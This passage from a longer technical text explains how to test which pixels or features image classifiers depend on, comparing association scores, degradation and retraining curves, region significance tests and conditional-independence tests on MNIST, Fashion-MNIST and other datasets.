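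### How much agreement follows from accuracy

The two passes use the same images, and an accurate network's predictions nearly match the labels, so we can bound how far apart the scores can be. Borgonovo and colleagues do not give the following bound, which is derived here.

Let $e$ be the share of images on which the prediction $\hat Y$ differs from the label $Y$. Each such image moves a share of $1/N$ out of one class and into another, so it adds at most $2/N$ to the 1-norm distance between the overall class shares of labels and predictions. That distance is therefore at most $2e$. The same count among the images where the pixel has the value $x$ gives at most $2e_x$, where $e_x$ is the error rate among those images. By the triangle inequality,

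$$\Big|\,\|p_Y-p_{Y\mid x}\|_1-\|p_{\hat Y}-p_{\hat Y\mid x}\|_1\Big|\;\le\;\|p_Y-p_{\hat Y}\|_1+\|p_{Y\mid x}-p_{\hat Y\mid x}\|_1\;\le\;2e+2e_x .$$

Averaged over all the values of the pixel, $e_x$ is simply $e$, so

$$\big|\,\xi_j^{Y}-\xi_j^{\hat Y}\big|\;\le\;4e .$$

The binned estimates satisfy the same bound if both passes use the same images and bins. If the network predicts each class exactly as often as it occurs, the first term is zero and the bound becomes $2e$. The Kuiper distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the same argument gives it a bound of $4e$.

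A network that is 99.5 per cent accurate, which is ordinary for MNIST, has $e=0.005$. Its two scores can differ by at most 0.02 at any pixel, on a scale that goes up to 1.8, whichever pixels the network uses. Its predictions therefore can't show clearly different dependence from the labels, a case that Borgonovo and colleagues allow for in accurate models.

The clothing network is less accurate, so the bound is looser. With $e=0.06$, the scores could differ by up to 0.24, ten times the average difference that Borgonovo and colleagues found, so accuracy alone does not guarantee scores that close. They are probably close because the network mostly confuses garments that look alike, such as shirts and T-shirts, and because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

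But even perfect agreement would not show which pixels the network relies on, because the second pass uses only the images and the predictions. Two networks that make the same prediction for every test image get the same score at every pixel, even if they rely on different pixels.

The three small examples show the same thing. Their predictions equal the labels, so the two passes agree exactly. In the copy example, both inputs get the maximum 1-norm score of 1, although the model ignores $X_2$. Both inputs of the exclusive-or score 0, and so does the suppressor $X_2$, although the models rely on all three. The two passes would also agree perfectly on the training images of a network that had memorised randomly assigned labels.

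Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that two highly correlated features will get similar scores even if the outcome is a function of only one of them. They suggest conditioning on the correlated features, which leads towards tests that hold other variables fixed, including the true label. Hahn says the Xi-method left open whether statistical dependence is enough to explain a network's behaviour, and he went on to remove pixels and measure the loss of accuracy.

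### What the comparison can reveal

The comparison is more informative when the model makes many mistakes, because the scores can then differ more. Borgonovo and colleagues also applied it to a random forest that predicted the quality grade of wines from eleven chemical measurements and was right only 66 per cent of the time. The bound is then 1.36, about as large as the highest possible score with these grades, so it allows almost any difference between the scores. Yet they differed by only 0.034 on average, with a rank correlation of 0.955. The comparison therefore shows that the forest's predictions depend on the measurements in much the same way as the true grades do, even though a third of the predictions are wrong.

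The forest never predicted grade 3, and among more than 2,500 wines it predicted grade 4 only 12 times and grade 8 only 82 times. Every measurement therefore had a score close to zero for grades 4 and 8.

The wine data also show that a real model can rely less on a feature than its association scores suggest. Alcohol ranked first by every measure. Density had one of the three highest association scores with both the labels and the predictions, but the permutation test ranked it much lower. Alcohol makes wine less dense, so density probably ranked lower because the forest got most of the same information from alcohol. The rank correlation between the permutation scores and the association scores was 0.79 for the labels and 0.71 for the predictions, well below the 0.955 between the two passes.

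In a third experiment, a naive Bayes classifier assigned passages to one of eight religious books from the counts of about 8,300 words. The permutation test gave no ranking because shuffling any single word's counts left the loss unchanged, whereas the association scores ranked words sensibly, with "tao" at the top for the *Tao Te Ching*. Borgonovo and colleagues explain that shuffling one word hardly alters the data, since most counts are zero, and that one word among thousands matters little. Both reasons also apply to single pixels, though less strongly. An association score can therefore help find candidates when single-feature shuffles are too weak to detect anything, as long as one then tests the candidates in groups.

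The comparison can also help detect whether the data have changed since training. Suppose Zalando began cropping its photographs differently, so that bags no longer reached the corners. One can calculate scores against the predictions on the new photographs, without labelling them, and compare these with the old scores against the labels. If pixels and labels were still related as before, the bound would hold apart from sampling error, and a difference of 0.2 at some pixel would require an error rate of at least 5 per cent. If the network was known to make fewer errors than that, something in the photographs must have changed, and the map of differences would show where. A small difference would not rule out a change, because the network could be making new mistakes that barely alter the scores of single pixels.

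### Too few bins, too many bins

The estimator's only setting is the number of bins. To see how much it matters, Borgonovo and colleagues invented a problem with a known answer. Two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if their sum is at least 1. The true 1-norm score of each number is 0.5. With 10,000 examples, the estimates were about the same for anywhere from 20 to 900 bins. They were too low with fewer bins and too high with more.

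The extreme cases show why. With a single bin, the class shares inside the bin are the overall shares, so the score is zero whatever the data. With as many bins as examples, each bin holds one example and is 100 per cent one class, so every variable appears to determine the label.

The image experiment uses only ten bins, fewer than this range suggests, but that may not matter much. In the invented problem, ten equal bins reduce the true squared 2-norm score by only 1 per cent, because the class probabilities change smoothly. Ten bins could do more harm if a narrow band of greys were typical of one garment. Pixels near the border are also difficult, because if a pixel is black in 95 per cent of 10,000 images, only 500 images remain to fill all the other bins.

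Sampling noise also raises the scores, since a distance can't be negative. With ten equally common classes and 1,000 images in each of ten bins, a pixel that is independent of the label would still get an estimated 1-norm score of about 0.07. This is three times the average difference between the two passes in the clothing experiment. The difference is less noisy than the individual scores, because both passes use the same images and share most of the noise, but the lowest scores on such a map are hard to distinguish from zero.

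Borgonovo and colleagues propose reducing the bias with the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on samples drawn with replacement from the data. The standard correction is twice the original estimate minus the average of the repeated estimates. Their formula reverses the two terms, which would make the bias larger.

### Groups of pixels and whole images

Scores for single pixels miss interactions like exclusive-or. The definition also allows scoring groups of pixels, which could detect them, but the number of bins multiplies with each added pixel. In the example that Borgonovo and colleagues give, 10,000 images in 25 bins leave 400 images per bin, while two pixels with 25 bins each leave only 16 images per combination. With ten equally common classes and 16 images per combination, a pair of pixels unrelated to the label would score about 0.6 from noise alone, a third of the maximum. Coarser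 bins help only for small groups, because a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has more than 33 million combinations even if each pixel is only "bright" or "dark".

Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis measure dependence without bins. Their method is based on the idea of giving each image a second label, drawn at random from the class probabilities for that image. The two labels always match if the image determines the class, and they are unrelated if image and class are independent. The second label can't be observed, so they use the label of the most similar other image in the dataset and measure how strongly the two labels are associated. The resulting coefficient is 0 only if image and label are independent, and 1 only if the image determines the label. It was 0.951 on the 10,000 MNIST test images, close to the 1 expected for digits that people can read.

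A conditional version measures what a further pixel adds to those already chosen. Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis used it to pick MNIST pixels one at a time, and stopped at 96 of the 784 pixels, when the next one appeared to add nothing. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 97.9 per cent accuracy when trained on those 96 pixels and 98.0 per cent when trained on all 784.

Ninety-six pixels, about an eighth of the image, are enough for nearly full accuracy, so the digits contain a lot of redundancy and accurate models can differ widely in which pixels they use. A network trained on whole images may rely on these pixels or on their neighbours, so an association map can reveal little about any one network. The search could also miss pixels that are informative only in combination, because it adds them one by one.

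Mutual information is harder to estimate between large groups of variables. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain that methods based on histograms or nearest neighbours need exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows, and often fail beyond about ten dimensions. Neural estimators instead train a network to tell genuine pairs of observations from mismatched ones. The better the network can do this, the more information the two groups of variables must share.

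Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that such estimates can be reliable if a few hidden factors account for the dependence. In one test, two 500-dimensional variables shared 4 bits of information. With ten hidden factors, 256 samples were enough for a nearly exact estimate, but with 500 factors, even 100,000 were too few. Because the number of factors is unknown in real data, they also provide a check. They split the data into two equal parts, then three, up to ten, and estimate the information in each part. If the estimate changes linearly as the parts shrink, they can extrapolate to an unlimited amount of data. Otherwise, they report that the estimate failed.

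One test of the method used pairs of MNIST images. The first image in each pair was a rotated and rescaled digit, and the second was a different example of the same digit under a cloudy random pattern. The two images shared nothing except which digit they showed, so their true mutual information was $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs, the method gave 3.13 bits with an error of 0.12. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, it would have underestimated the true value.

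That is impressive for 784 dimensions on each side, and suggests that one could estimate how much information a whole patch carries about the label or the prediction. There are only ten classes, so a few hidden factors may well be enough. But the test measured a large amount of information between whole images, and its margin of error exceeds the 0.09 bits that the corner pixel carries in the bags and trousers example. Comparing two patches that differ by so little would need a more precise estimate.

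Sliced mutual information is a substitute that takes less computation. It projects both sets of variables onto random directions, so that each becomes a single number, and averages the mutual information between the two numbers over many such projections. Like mutual information, it is zero only when the two sets are independent. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov et al., 2025) shows that its size can be badly misleading. The paper considers two Gaussian vectors with $d$ coordinates each, where each coordinate of one is correlated with the matching coordinate of the other. As $d$ grows, the true mutual information grows in proportion, while the sliced version shrinks towards zero. Even when one vector almost completely determines the other, the sliced value can't exceed $3/(d-1)$ in natural-logarithm units. For 784 coordinates, that is less than 0.006 bits.

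The measure is also biased towards repetition. Semenenko and colleagues took five numbers that were nearly copies of one another, added noise, and measured how much information about the originals survived. Removing the correlation before adding noise raised the true information from 3.04 to 7.48 units but lowered the sliced value from 1.82 to 0.17. When they trained a convolutional network to summarise MNIST digits in two numbers by maximising sliced information, the summaries collapsed within ten rounds of training. Maximising ordinary mutual information instead kept the digits in separate clusters.

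Neighbouring pixels on a sleeve are nearly identical, so ranking patches by sliced information might place a uniform patch of fabric above one with more varied evidence about the class. The size of this effect is uncertain because the exact formulas of Semenenko and colleagues cover only pairs of Gaussian vectors that both have many coordinates, whereas a class label is a single variable with ten values.

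## Removing pixels in order of their dependence on the label

An association score is computed only from the images and their labels, so testing whether a network relies on the high-scoring pixels requires changing those pixels and running the network again. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Hahn ranked the 784 pixel positions by their association with the true label, blanked them in every image from the highest-ranked down, and recorded the accuracy of the same trained network as more pixels were blanked.

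The result is a degradation curve, which plots accuracy against the number or share of pixels removed in a stated order. If the network relies on the pixels that depend on the label, removing those pixels first should make the curve fall quickly. Hahn expected this because an accurate network must approximate the true relation between image and label, so whatever matters in the data should also matter in the network. He adds that nobody can prove this in general. The copy example is a counterexample, since its model is always right but never uses $X_2$.

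The network was a LeNet, an early convolutional design by LeCun and colleagues. Its layers were in the same order as those of the network in the Xi-method's clothing experiment.

### Five orders of removal

Hahn first checked whether the choice of distance affects the association ranking. He compared the 1-norm, the squared 2-norm, the Kuiper distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Hellinger distance, which is $1-\sum_l\sqrt{p_lq_l}$. Rank correlations between the resulting rankings were above 0.8 on both datasets.

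An ordinary rank correlation gives as much weight to the order of the useless pixels near the border as to the order of the best ones. Hahn therefore also correlated the rankings' Savage scores, which emphasise the top. A pixel with rank $r$ among $d$ pixels gets the score

$$s=\sum_{j=r}^{d}\frac1j .$$

With 784 pixels, the top pixel scores about 7.2, the second about 6.2 and the last about 0.001. By this measure, the correlations between the rankings were still above 0.8 on MNIST and above 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Hahn used the Kuiper ranking from then on, and says the other distances give similar results.

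For comparison he needed a ranking that takes the network into account, and chose layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts with the network's output score for an image and passes it back layer by layer until every pixel has a share. If unit $i$ has the value $x_i$ and feeds into unit $j$ of the next layer with weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$, and its relevance is

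$$R_i^{(l)}=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j^{(l+1)} .$$

Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and receives two pixels of brightness 1 and 0.5, each with weight 2. The contributions are 2 and 1, so the pixels get relevances of 4 and 2. Each unit passes on all of its relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output score. Hahn averaged each pixel's relevance over all images to get one ranking for the whole dataset.

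Unlike an association score, LRP uses the network's weights, so in the copy example it gives all the relevance to $X_1$ and none to $X_2$, which the network doesn't read. But averaging relevance over inputs can hide the network's reliance on a pixel. In the suppressor example, let the score of the predicted class be $Y(X_1-X_2)$, which always equals 1. LRP gives $X_1$ a relevance of $1+YN$ and $X_2$ a relevance of $-YN$. Since $YN$ is $1$ and $-1$ equally often, the averages are 1 and 0, although shuffling $X_2$ makes the model wrong a quarter of the time. The rule also gives no relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. If the dark background is stored as zero, the gap between two trouser legs gets no relevance, even in a network that recognises trousers by that gap.

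Hahn added three more orders as benchmarks:

- Structured deletion removes pixels in a spiral from the centre of the image outwards. It uses neither the labels nor the network, only the fact that the images are centred.
- Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of pixels that vary most across the images. Hahn took the 50 pixels with the most influence on the first component, then 50 new ones from the second, and so on. This order doesn't use the labels or the network either.
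- Random removal draws the next pixel from all those still left.

On MNIST, the principal-component ranking had a rank correlation of only about 0.6 to 0.7 with the association rankings, and 0.3 to 0.5 when computed with Savage scores, so its first pixels differ noticeably from theirs.

### How fast accuracy fell

Hahn set the pixels to white, black, grey or a random shade of grey instead of removing them, because the network requires 784 inputs. He kept the network's weights fixed. The table gives the approximate drops in accuracy he reports, in percentage points. A dash means he gives no figure.

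| Dataset | New colour | Pixels changed | Association (Kuiper) | LRP | Spiral from centre | Principal components | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | very little |
| MNIST | White | 100 | 30–40 | 30–40 | 30–40 | 65 | very little |
| MNIST | Black | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | almost 0 | – |
| MNIST | Grey | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | White | 80 | 20 | 20 | less than random | 20 | – |
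| Fashion-MNIST | Black | 100 | 10 | 35 | – | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Grey | 100 | 5–8 | 25 | 5–8 | 5–8 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random grey | 100 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

On the digits, the association order lowered accuracy about as fast as LRP, even though computing it requires no network. But the spiral lowered accuracy at least as fast, because digits sit in the middle of the frame and any order that starts there will lower accuracy. The association order's result therefore isn't good evidence that the network relies on the pixels that depend most on the label.

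The orders differ more clearly on the clothing images. LRP caused the larger early drop with all four colours, and after 100 pixels its drop exceeded that of the association order by 25 points with black and 10 with random greys. The association curve later crossed the LRP curve, after about 170 pixels with grey and 120 with random greys, and with white it fell by far the fastest after 80 pixels. The network therefore seems to have relied heavily on some pixels that the association order ranked well below the top.

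Hahn writes that there is no straightforward answer, because the results vary with the dataset and the colour used to repaint the pixels, but he concludes that features with a strong statistical dependence on the label are also important for the trained network. The results support a modest version of this conclusion. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the 100 pixels most associated with the label with random greys lowered accuracy by 15 points, compared with 2 points for 100 random pixels.

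Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because neighbouring pixels are partly redundant. An association ranking tends to put neighbours next to each other, so its first 100 pixels form clumps, and repainting a clump removes all the information in that area. A hundred random pixels are scattered, and most still have intact neighbours that carry much the same information. A fairer control would move the clumps to random places while keeping their shapes.

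### Why the colour matters so much

On MNIST, painting the first 100 pixels in the principal-component order white lowered accuracy by 65 points. Painting them grey lowered it by about 10, and painting them black had almost no effect. The network, the pixels and the lost information were the same each time, since a pixel with the same value in every image carries no information, whatever that value is. The difference of more than 50 points between white and the other two colours must therefore come from how the network responds to the new colour.

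Ordinary training digits don't contain a solid white block in a fixed place. The network's filters respond to the block's edges as they would to the edges of a pen stroke, and later layers combine these responses with those from the real strokes. The block can therefore change the network's answer even if the network did not rely on the pixels it covers. The objection to impossible inputs is stronger here than for shuffling, because repainting can give a pixel a value outside its usual range.

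Hahn explains the difference between painting pixels white and painting them black by describing the images as black digits on a white background. In such images, most of the important pixels are already black, so painting them black changes little. But the usual MNIST files store the background as zero, which most software displays as black. If the network received the digits in that form, painting pixels black erased strokes, while painting them white added a bright patch to every image. The unfamiliar patch, rather than the loss of important pixels, would then explain why painting pixels white caused the larger drop.

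The clothing images are known to be light on dark, because Zalando's researchers made the background dark. This probably explains why the spiral did worse than random removal with white but was the most damaging order at first with black. Most garments are fairly bright in the middle, so white paint changes little there and black paint makes a hole. The dark background may also explain part of LRP's large lead with black. The propagation rule favours pixels that are often bright, which black paint changes most, while the association ranking also includes pixels that are informative because they are often dark, such as those in the gap between trouser legs.

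When Hahn changed MNIST pixels to random greys in the principal-component order, accuracy fell at first and then rose strongly after 100 pixels. Each further change removes information, so the best possible classifier could only have got worse. But a fixed network can recover if later changes offset the disruption from earlier ones.

The weights are fixed and only the chosen pixels change, so a drop in accuracy proves that the network's answers respond to those pixels, which the comparison of association scores could not show. The drop doesn't measure how much the network depends on the pixels' usual content, however. Shuffling the first 100 pixels across images as one block would be a better test, because each image would receive values that those pixels had together in a real digit.

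### Training a new network after each removal

Another remedy is to train a new network on the blanked images. *GANMEX* and many other papers on attribution do this with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a procedure from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR ranks the pixels, blanks a given share of them from the top of the ranking in both the training and test images, trains the network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. It then repeats this with larger shares. Because training involves chance, ROAR trains five networks for each ranking and share. Testing Hahn's five rankings at ten shares would need 250 networks.

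Retraining removes much of the effect of unfamiliar colours. In an artificial dataset where the useless features were removed first, accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove. A new network can learn to ignore a white block in a fixed place, so the large difference Hahn found between black and white should mostly disappear after retraining.

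But the new network is not the one whose behaviour needed explaining. Let $S$ be the removed pixels, $X_{-S}$ the remaining ones and $c$ the colour of the blanks. The accuracy of the original network $f$ on the blanked images can't exceed that of the best classifier for the remaining pixels:

$$P\big(f(c,X_{-S})=Y\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_y\,p(y\mid X_{-S})\Big].$$

The inequality holds because the original network, applied to images with blanked pixels, is itself a classifier that uses only the remaining pixels. Degradation curves without retraining measure the left-hand side. Retraining is meant to estimate the right-hand side, which doesn't contain $f$, so the original network affects a retraining curve only if someone used it to choose the order of removal.

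In the copy example, the original model uses only $X_1$. Replacing $X_1$ with zero makes the model give the same answer for every input, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. A retrained model uses $X_2$ instead and is 100 per cent accurate. The flat retraining curve therefore does not show that the original model ignores $X_1$.

The two sides of the inequality can differ for two reasons. The original network may use pixels whose information is also available elsewhere, as in the copy example, and the blanks may disrupt it because they are unfamiliar. Retraining removes both effects, so it also removes the reliance on redundant pixels that a test of the original network should detect.

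*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a network chose one class over another, also treats retraining scores as a sign of how well an explanation finds the dataset's key features, not as a measurement of one particular model.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* also acknowledges that if a set of variables is completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Images contain a great deal of redundancy, as an experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) shows. It removed pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in the order given by several attribution methods. For DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy after retraining did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

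The paper concludes that the other methods select the important features. The difference could also come from how smooth the maps are. The three methods with flat curves tend to produce grainy maps, so removing their top pixels leaves many neighbours in place, and a new network can learn to infer the missing pixels from them. Methods with smooth maps remove whole patches. The paper tested this idea by smoothing the maps of its own method, which then performed about as well as the two leading methods, whose maps were already smooth.

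*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in favour of blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related benchmark called ROAD. Its argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A blurred map is computed from the sharp one, so it can't contain more information about the network. If blurring improves the score, the score must depend on something other than that information.

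Retraining carries a further risk when each image has its own ranking, as with attribution methods, because the new network can identify the class from the shape of the removed region. For example, if the method marks the whole of every garment and the marked pixels are replaced with white, a pair of trousers becomes a white silhouette of trousers. Hahn's rankings avoid this because he removed the same positions from every image.

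### Testing whether a region adds anything

A retraining curve shows how far accuracy falls, but small falls also happen by chance. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, turn the comparison into a statistical test for a whole region of the image. Let $Z$ be the image with the region $S$ set to a constant. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor from the full image and $g^*$ the best possible predictor from $Z$, and write $R$ and $R_S$ for their expected losses. The null hypothesis is that the region makes no difference:

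$$H_0:\;R(f^*)-R_S(g^*)=0 .$$

If the label is conditionally independent of the region given the rest of the image, $H_0$ is true for any loss. The converse also holds for cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the true class a low probability. It can fail when the loss is the share of wrong answers, because an informative region does not always affect accuracy. For example, a region might raise the probability of a 9 from 70 to 90 per cent in some images without ever changing the best guess.

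The best predictors are unknown, so the test estimates them. One splits the data, trains a network $\hat f$ on the full images of the first part and another network $\hat g$ on the blanked versions, and compares their losses on the $m$ images of the second part:

$$\Delta_j=L\big(\hat f(X_j),Y_j\big)-L\big(\hat g(Z_j),Y_j\big)+\rho\,\varepsilon_j,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{\sum_j\Delta_j}{\sqrt m\,\hat\sigma} .$$

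Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the region matters, $\hat f$ has the lower loss and $\Lambda$ is well below zero. The $p$-value is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\Lambda$.

The term $\rho\,\varepsilon_j$ is random noise added by the test. If the region is irrelevant, the two networks become more alike as the training data grow, and the spread of the differences shrinks towards zero. The networks' small remaining errors can then look large by comparison. In a simulation by Dai and colleagues with irrelevant features, a test at the 5 per cent level without added noise gave false alarms in 8.3 per cent of cases with 2,000 examples and in 19.3 per cent with 10,000. With the noise, the rate stayed between 5.3 and 6.1 per cent. Another version of the test needs no noise because it evaluates the two networks on separate halves of the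 second part, but it detects real effects less often.

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on 14,251 MNIST images of the digits 7 and 9, with a standard convolutional network. They chose three rectangles:

| Region | $p$-value, version with noise | $p$-value, version with halves |
|---|---|---|
| Rows 19–28, columns 13–20 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Rows 21–28, columns 4–13 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Rows 7–16, columns 9–16 | $1.4\times10^{-13}$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |

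The third rectangle covers the upper part of the digit, where a 9 closes its loop and a 7 usually leaves a gap. The other two lie at the bottom, where both digits have little more than a stem, so the results match what a person would expect. Dai and colleagues treat the null hypothesis as true for these two because of how the digits look, but a $p$-value of 0.17 doesn't establish that a region carries no extra information.

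Dai and colleagues' experiment with faces shows more clearly what the test measures. A network had to recognise seven expressions, such as anger and surprise, in 11,709 small greyscale photographs. Blanking only the left eye gave a $p$-value of 0.16 and blanking only the right gave 0.36, so neither was significant. Blanking both gave 0.006. They suggest that when one eye is blanked, the other still supplies its information, since faces are roughly symmetrical.

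A network might recognise expressions from the left eye alone. Shuffling the left eye across photographs would ruin its predictions, but the test would still find the left eye insignificant, because the second network, trained without it, can use the right one. This is the correct result for the question that Dai and colleagues ask. They emphasise that their hypothesis concerns the best possible predictors, not any network trained on a particular sample.

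Their criticism of permutation tests also depends on this difference. In one of their simulations, a test that trains a model once and then shuffles the features on held-out data rejected true null hypotheses far too often. Shuffling breaks the link between the tested features and the rest, which their null hypothesis leaves intact, so a model that uses a redundant feature will do worse after the shuffle even though the feature adds no information about the label beyond the other features. Rejecting the null hypothesis in this case is an error if the test is for conditional independence, but correct if it is for reliance.

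In another experiment, they ranked the pixels of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by applying an attribution method to AlexNet, then ran the significance test with a different architecture, ResNet50. The top 5 per cent of pixels were not significant, with a $p$-value of 0.31, but the top 10 per cent were, with a $p$-value of 0.006. The pixels ranked highest using AlexNet therefore help ResNet50, which is good evidence that they contain information about the class that is hard to get from the rest of the photograph. The test does not measure how much AlexNet itself relies on them.

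### A new classifier needs few pixels

A classifier retrained on a small selection of pixels can be almost as accurate as one trained on the whole image. Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis trained a classifier on the 96 MNIST pixels they had selected, in effect removing 88 per cent of the image and retraining, and lost 0.1 points of accuracy.

Their selection rule uses their dependence coefficient, $\psi$, which runs from 0 to 1. The value of adding a pixel $Z$ to the set $X$ already chosen is

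$$\psi(Z,Y\mid X)=\frac{\psi\big((X,Z),Y\big)-\psi(X,Y)}{1-\psi(X,Y)},$$

the share of the remaining distance to 1 that the new pixel covers. At each step the rule takes the pixel with the largest estimated value, and it stops when no pixel has a value above zero. The rule contains no model, so it can't favour the pixels that some particular network reads.

The rule does not preserve accuracy on every dataset. On a collection of emails, it kept 14 of 57 features, and a random forest trained on those detected spam with 91.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.9 per cent for one trained on all 57. The loss on MNIST is therefore tiny because the digit images are so redundant.

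The classifier in the MNIST test was a set of decision trees, which don't share weights between positions as a convolutional network does. The result still bears on convolutional networks because it concerns the redundancy of the pixels themselves. But a convolutional network trained on whole digits hasn't been trained on images of 96 isolated pixels, so blanking the other 688 could ruin its accuracy. A large drop wouldn't contradict the MNIST result, because it would measure how much the network uses the 688 blanked pixels, while the retrained classifier's accuracy measures how much information about the label the remaining 96 contain.

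Selection can also happen during training. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, put a square matrix $B$ in front of an ordinary network $g$, so that the prediction is $g(BX)$. For a 28 by 28 image, $B$ has 784 rows and 784 columns. Pixel $j$ can enter the network only through the weights in column $j$. A penalty during training pushes weak columns towards zero, and the program sets those below a threshold to exactly zero. A similar penalty on the rows limits how many combinations of pixels the network uses. Tan and colleagues report that, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method picks out characteristic strokes of the digits and regions specific to particular garments.

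If column $j$ is zero, changing pixel $j$ can't change the trained network's output for any image, which is the strictest form of irrelevance that Raskutti and colleagues define. Checking this doesn't require shuffling or blanking the pixel. A nonzero column doesn't prove that the pixel affects the output, because $g$ might not depend on the combination that includes the pixel.

As in the copy example, the selected set need not be the only one that works. Selections differed widely on another dataset used by Tan and colleagues, where the task is to predict the number of comments on blog posts from 280 features. Over ten runs, their method kept 31 features on average, while three competing methods kept 33, 137 and 180. For the last two, the number of features kept had a standard deviation of about 85 across runs. The two methods that kept about 30 features had quite different prediction errors,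 0.36 and 0.49 (lower is better).

Even a perfect selection would apply only to the network that made it. A convolutional layer shares its weights across positions, so it has no column that training could set to zero for the corner pixel alone. Testing whether a convolutional network ignores that pixel therefore still requires changing the pixel.

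## Testing whether predictions still depend on a feature once the label is known

Some features of an image are hard to change on their own. Editing a photograph of a lopsided mole to make it symmetrical also changes the mole's area, average colour and border, and there are many ways to do it. Shuffling and blanking are therefore little help in finding out whether a skin-cancer classifier uses symmetry. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020) propose a test that leaves the images unchanged and checks whether the network's output still depends on the feature among images with the same true label.

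Holding the label fixed removes the dependence that comes from the class alone. For example, the output of the network that recognises bags by their handles varies with the brightness of the corner across all images, but it need not do so among bags alone, where a bright corner may be unrelated to the handle.

### The causal diagram

Reimers and colleagues treat training and prediction as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the one helps to determine the other. Let $F$ be the feature in question, $\bar F$ all the features that are independent of it, and $s$ the network's output score. The arrows are

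$$Y\to\text{training set}\to\text{weights}\to s,\qquad Y\to\bar F\to s,\qquad Y\to F,\qquad F\overset{?}{\longrightarrow}s .$$

The label affects which features an image has, the training images determine the weights, and the weights and some of the features determine the output. Whether there is an arrow from $F$ to $s$ remains open.

To settle this, they use the common cause principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two variables are dependent, then either one of them causes the other or a third variable causes both. The output can't cause the feature, because the network calculates the output only after the image exists. The label is the only variable in the diagram that leads to both $F$ and $s$, and holding it fixed removes its influence. If $F$ and $s$ are still dependent, the only explanation left is that $F$ affects $s$. The null hypothesis is therefore

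$$H_0:\;F\perp s\mid Y,$$

and Reimers and colleagues conclude that the network uses the feature if a statistical test rejects it. The test needs only three numbers per image (the feature, the output and the label), so it works without access to the network's weights.

Reimers and colleagues illustrate the idea with small noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven patterns of 3 by 2 pixels occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the classes apart. The network has a single 3 by 2 filter and keeps only the filter's highest response, so it can use only one pattern, which can be identified from the filter's weights. Correlation couldn't identify the pattern, because each of the seven accounted for at least 97.8 per cent of the variance in the output. They then tested the partial correlation, which here measures the linear relation that remains within the classes.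 Only the pattern that matched the filter was significant, with a $p$-value that rounded to zero. The $p$-values of the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

### Objects, birds and moles

For photographs, Reimers and colleagues needed a test that also detects nonlinear dependence. They chose RCoT, which passes the feature, the output and the label through randomly chosen wave-shaped functions and checks for correlations that remain after accounting for the label. They applied it to two networks, ML-GCN and SRN, that recognise 80 kinds of object in the COCO photographs. The table gives the number of classes for which they found each feature relevant, at a significance level of 0.001.

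| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Left or right half of the image | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half of the image | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

ML-GCN was trained with random left-right flips, so it makes sense that horizontal position mattered for far fewer classes than vertical position. An attribution map could not have shown this difference, because it can highlight an object but not the object's position as a separate feature.

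In a classifier of skin lesions, symmetry was relevant to the score for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth ($p=0.022$), but not to the score for melanoma ($p=0.63$). Another classifier distinguished two species of sparrow that differ in their white throats and the yellow patches near their eyes. The test found no sign that the size or colour of either marking was relevant ($p$-values from 0.33 to 0.45). Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network uses features a person wouldn't choose. But they had only 120 photographs, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

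### Threes and eights during training

In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) used the test on MNIST to follow how a network's features change as it learns. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers to separate threes from eights, and repeated the test after each of the 500 epochs, or passes through the training images.

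Their features were twenty distances. Each compares an image $u$ with a prototype $v$, a representative image of one class:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

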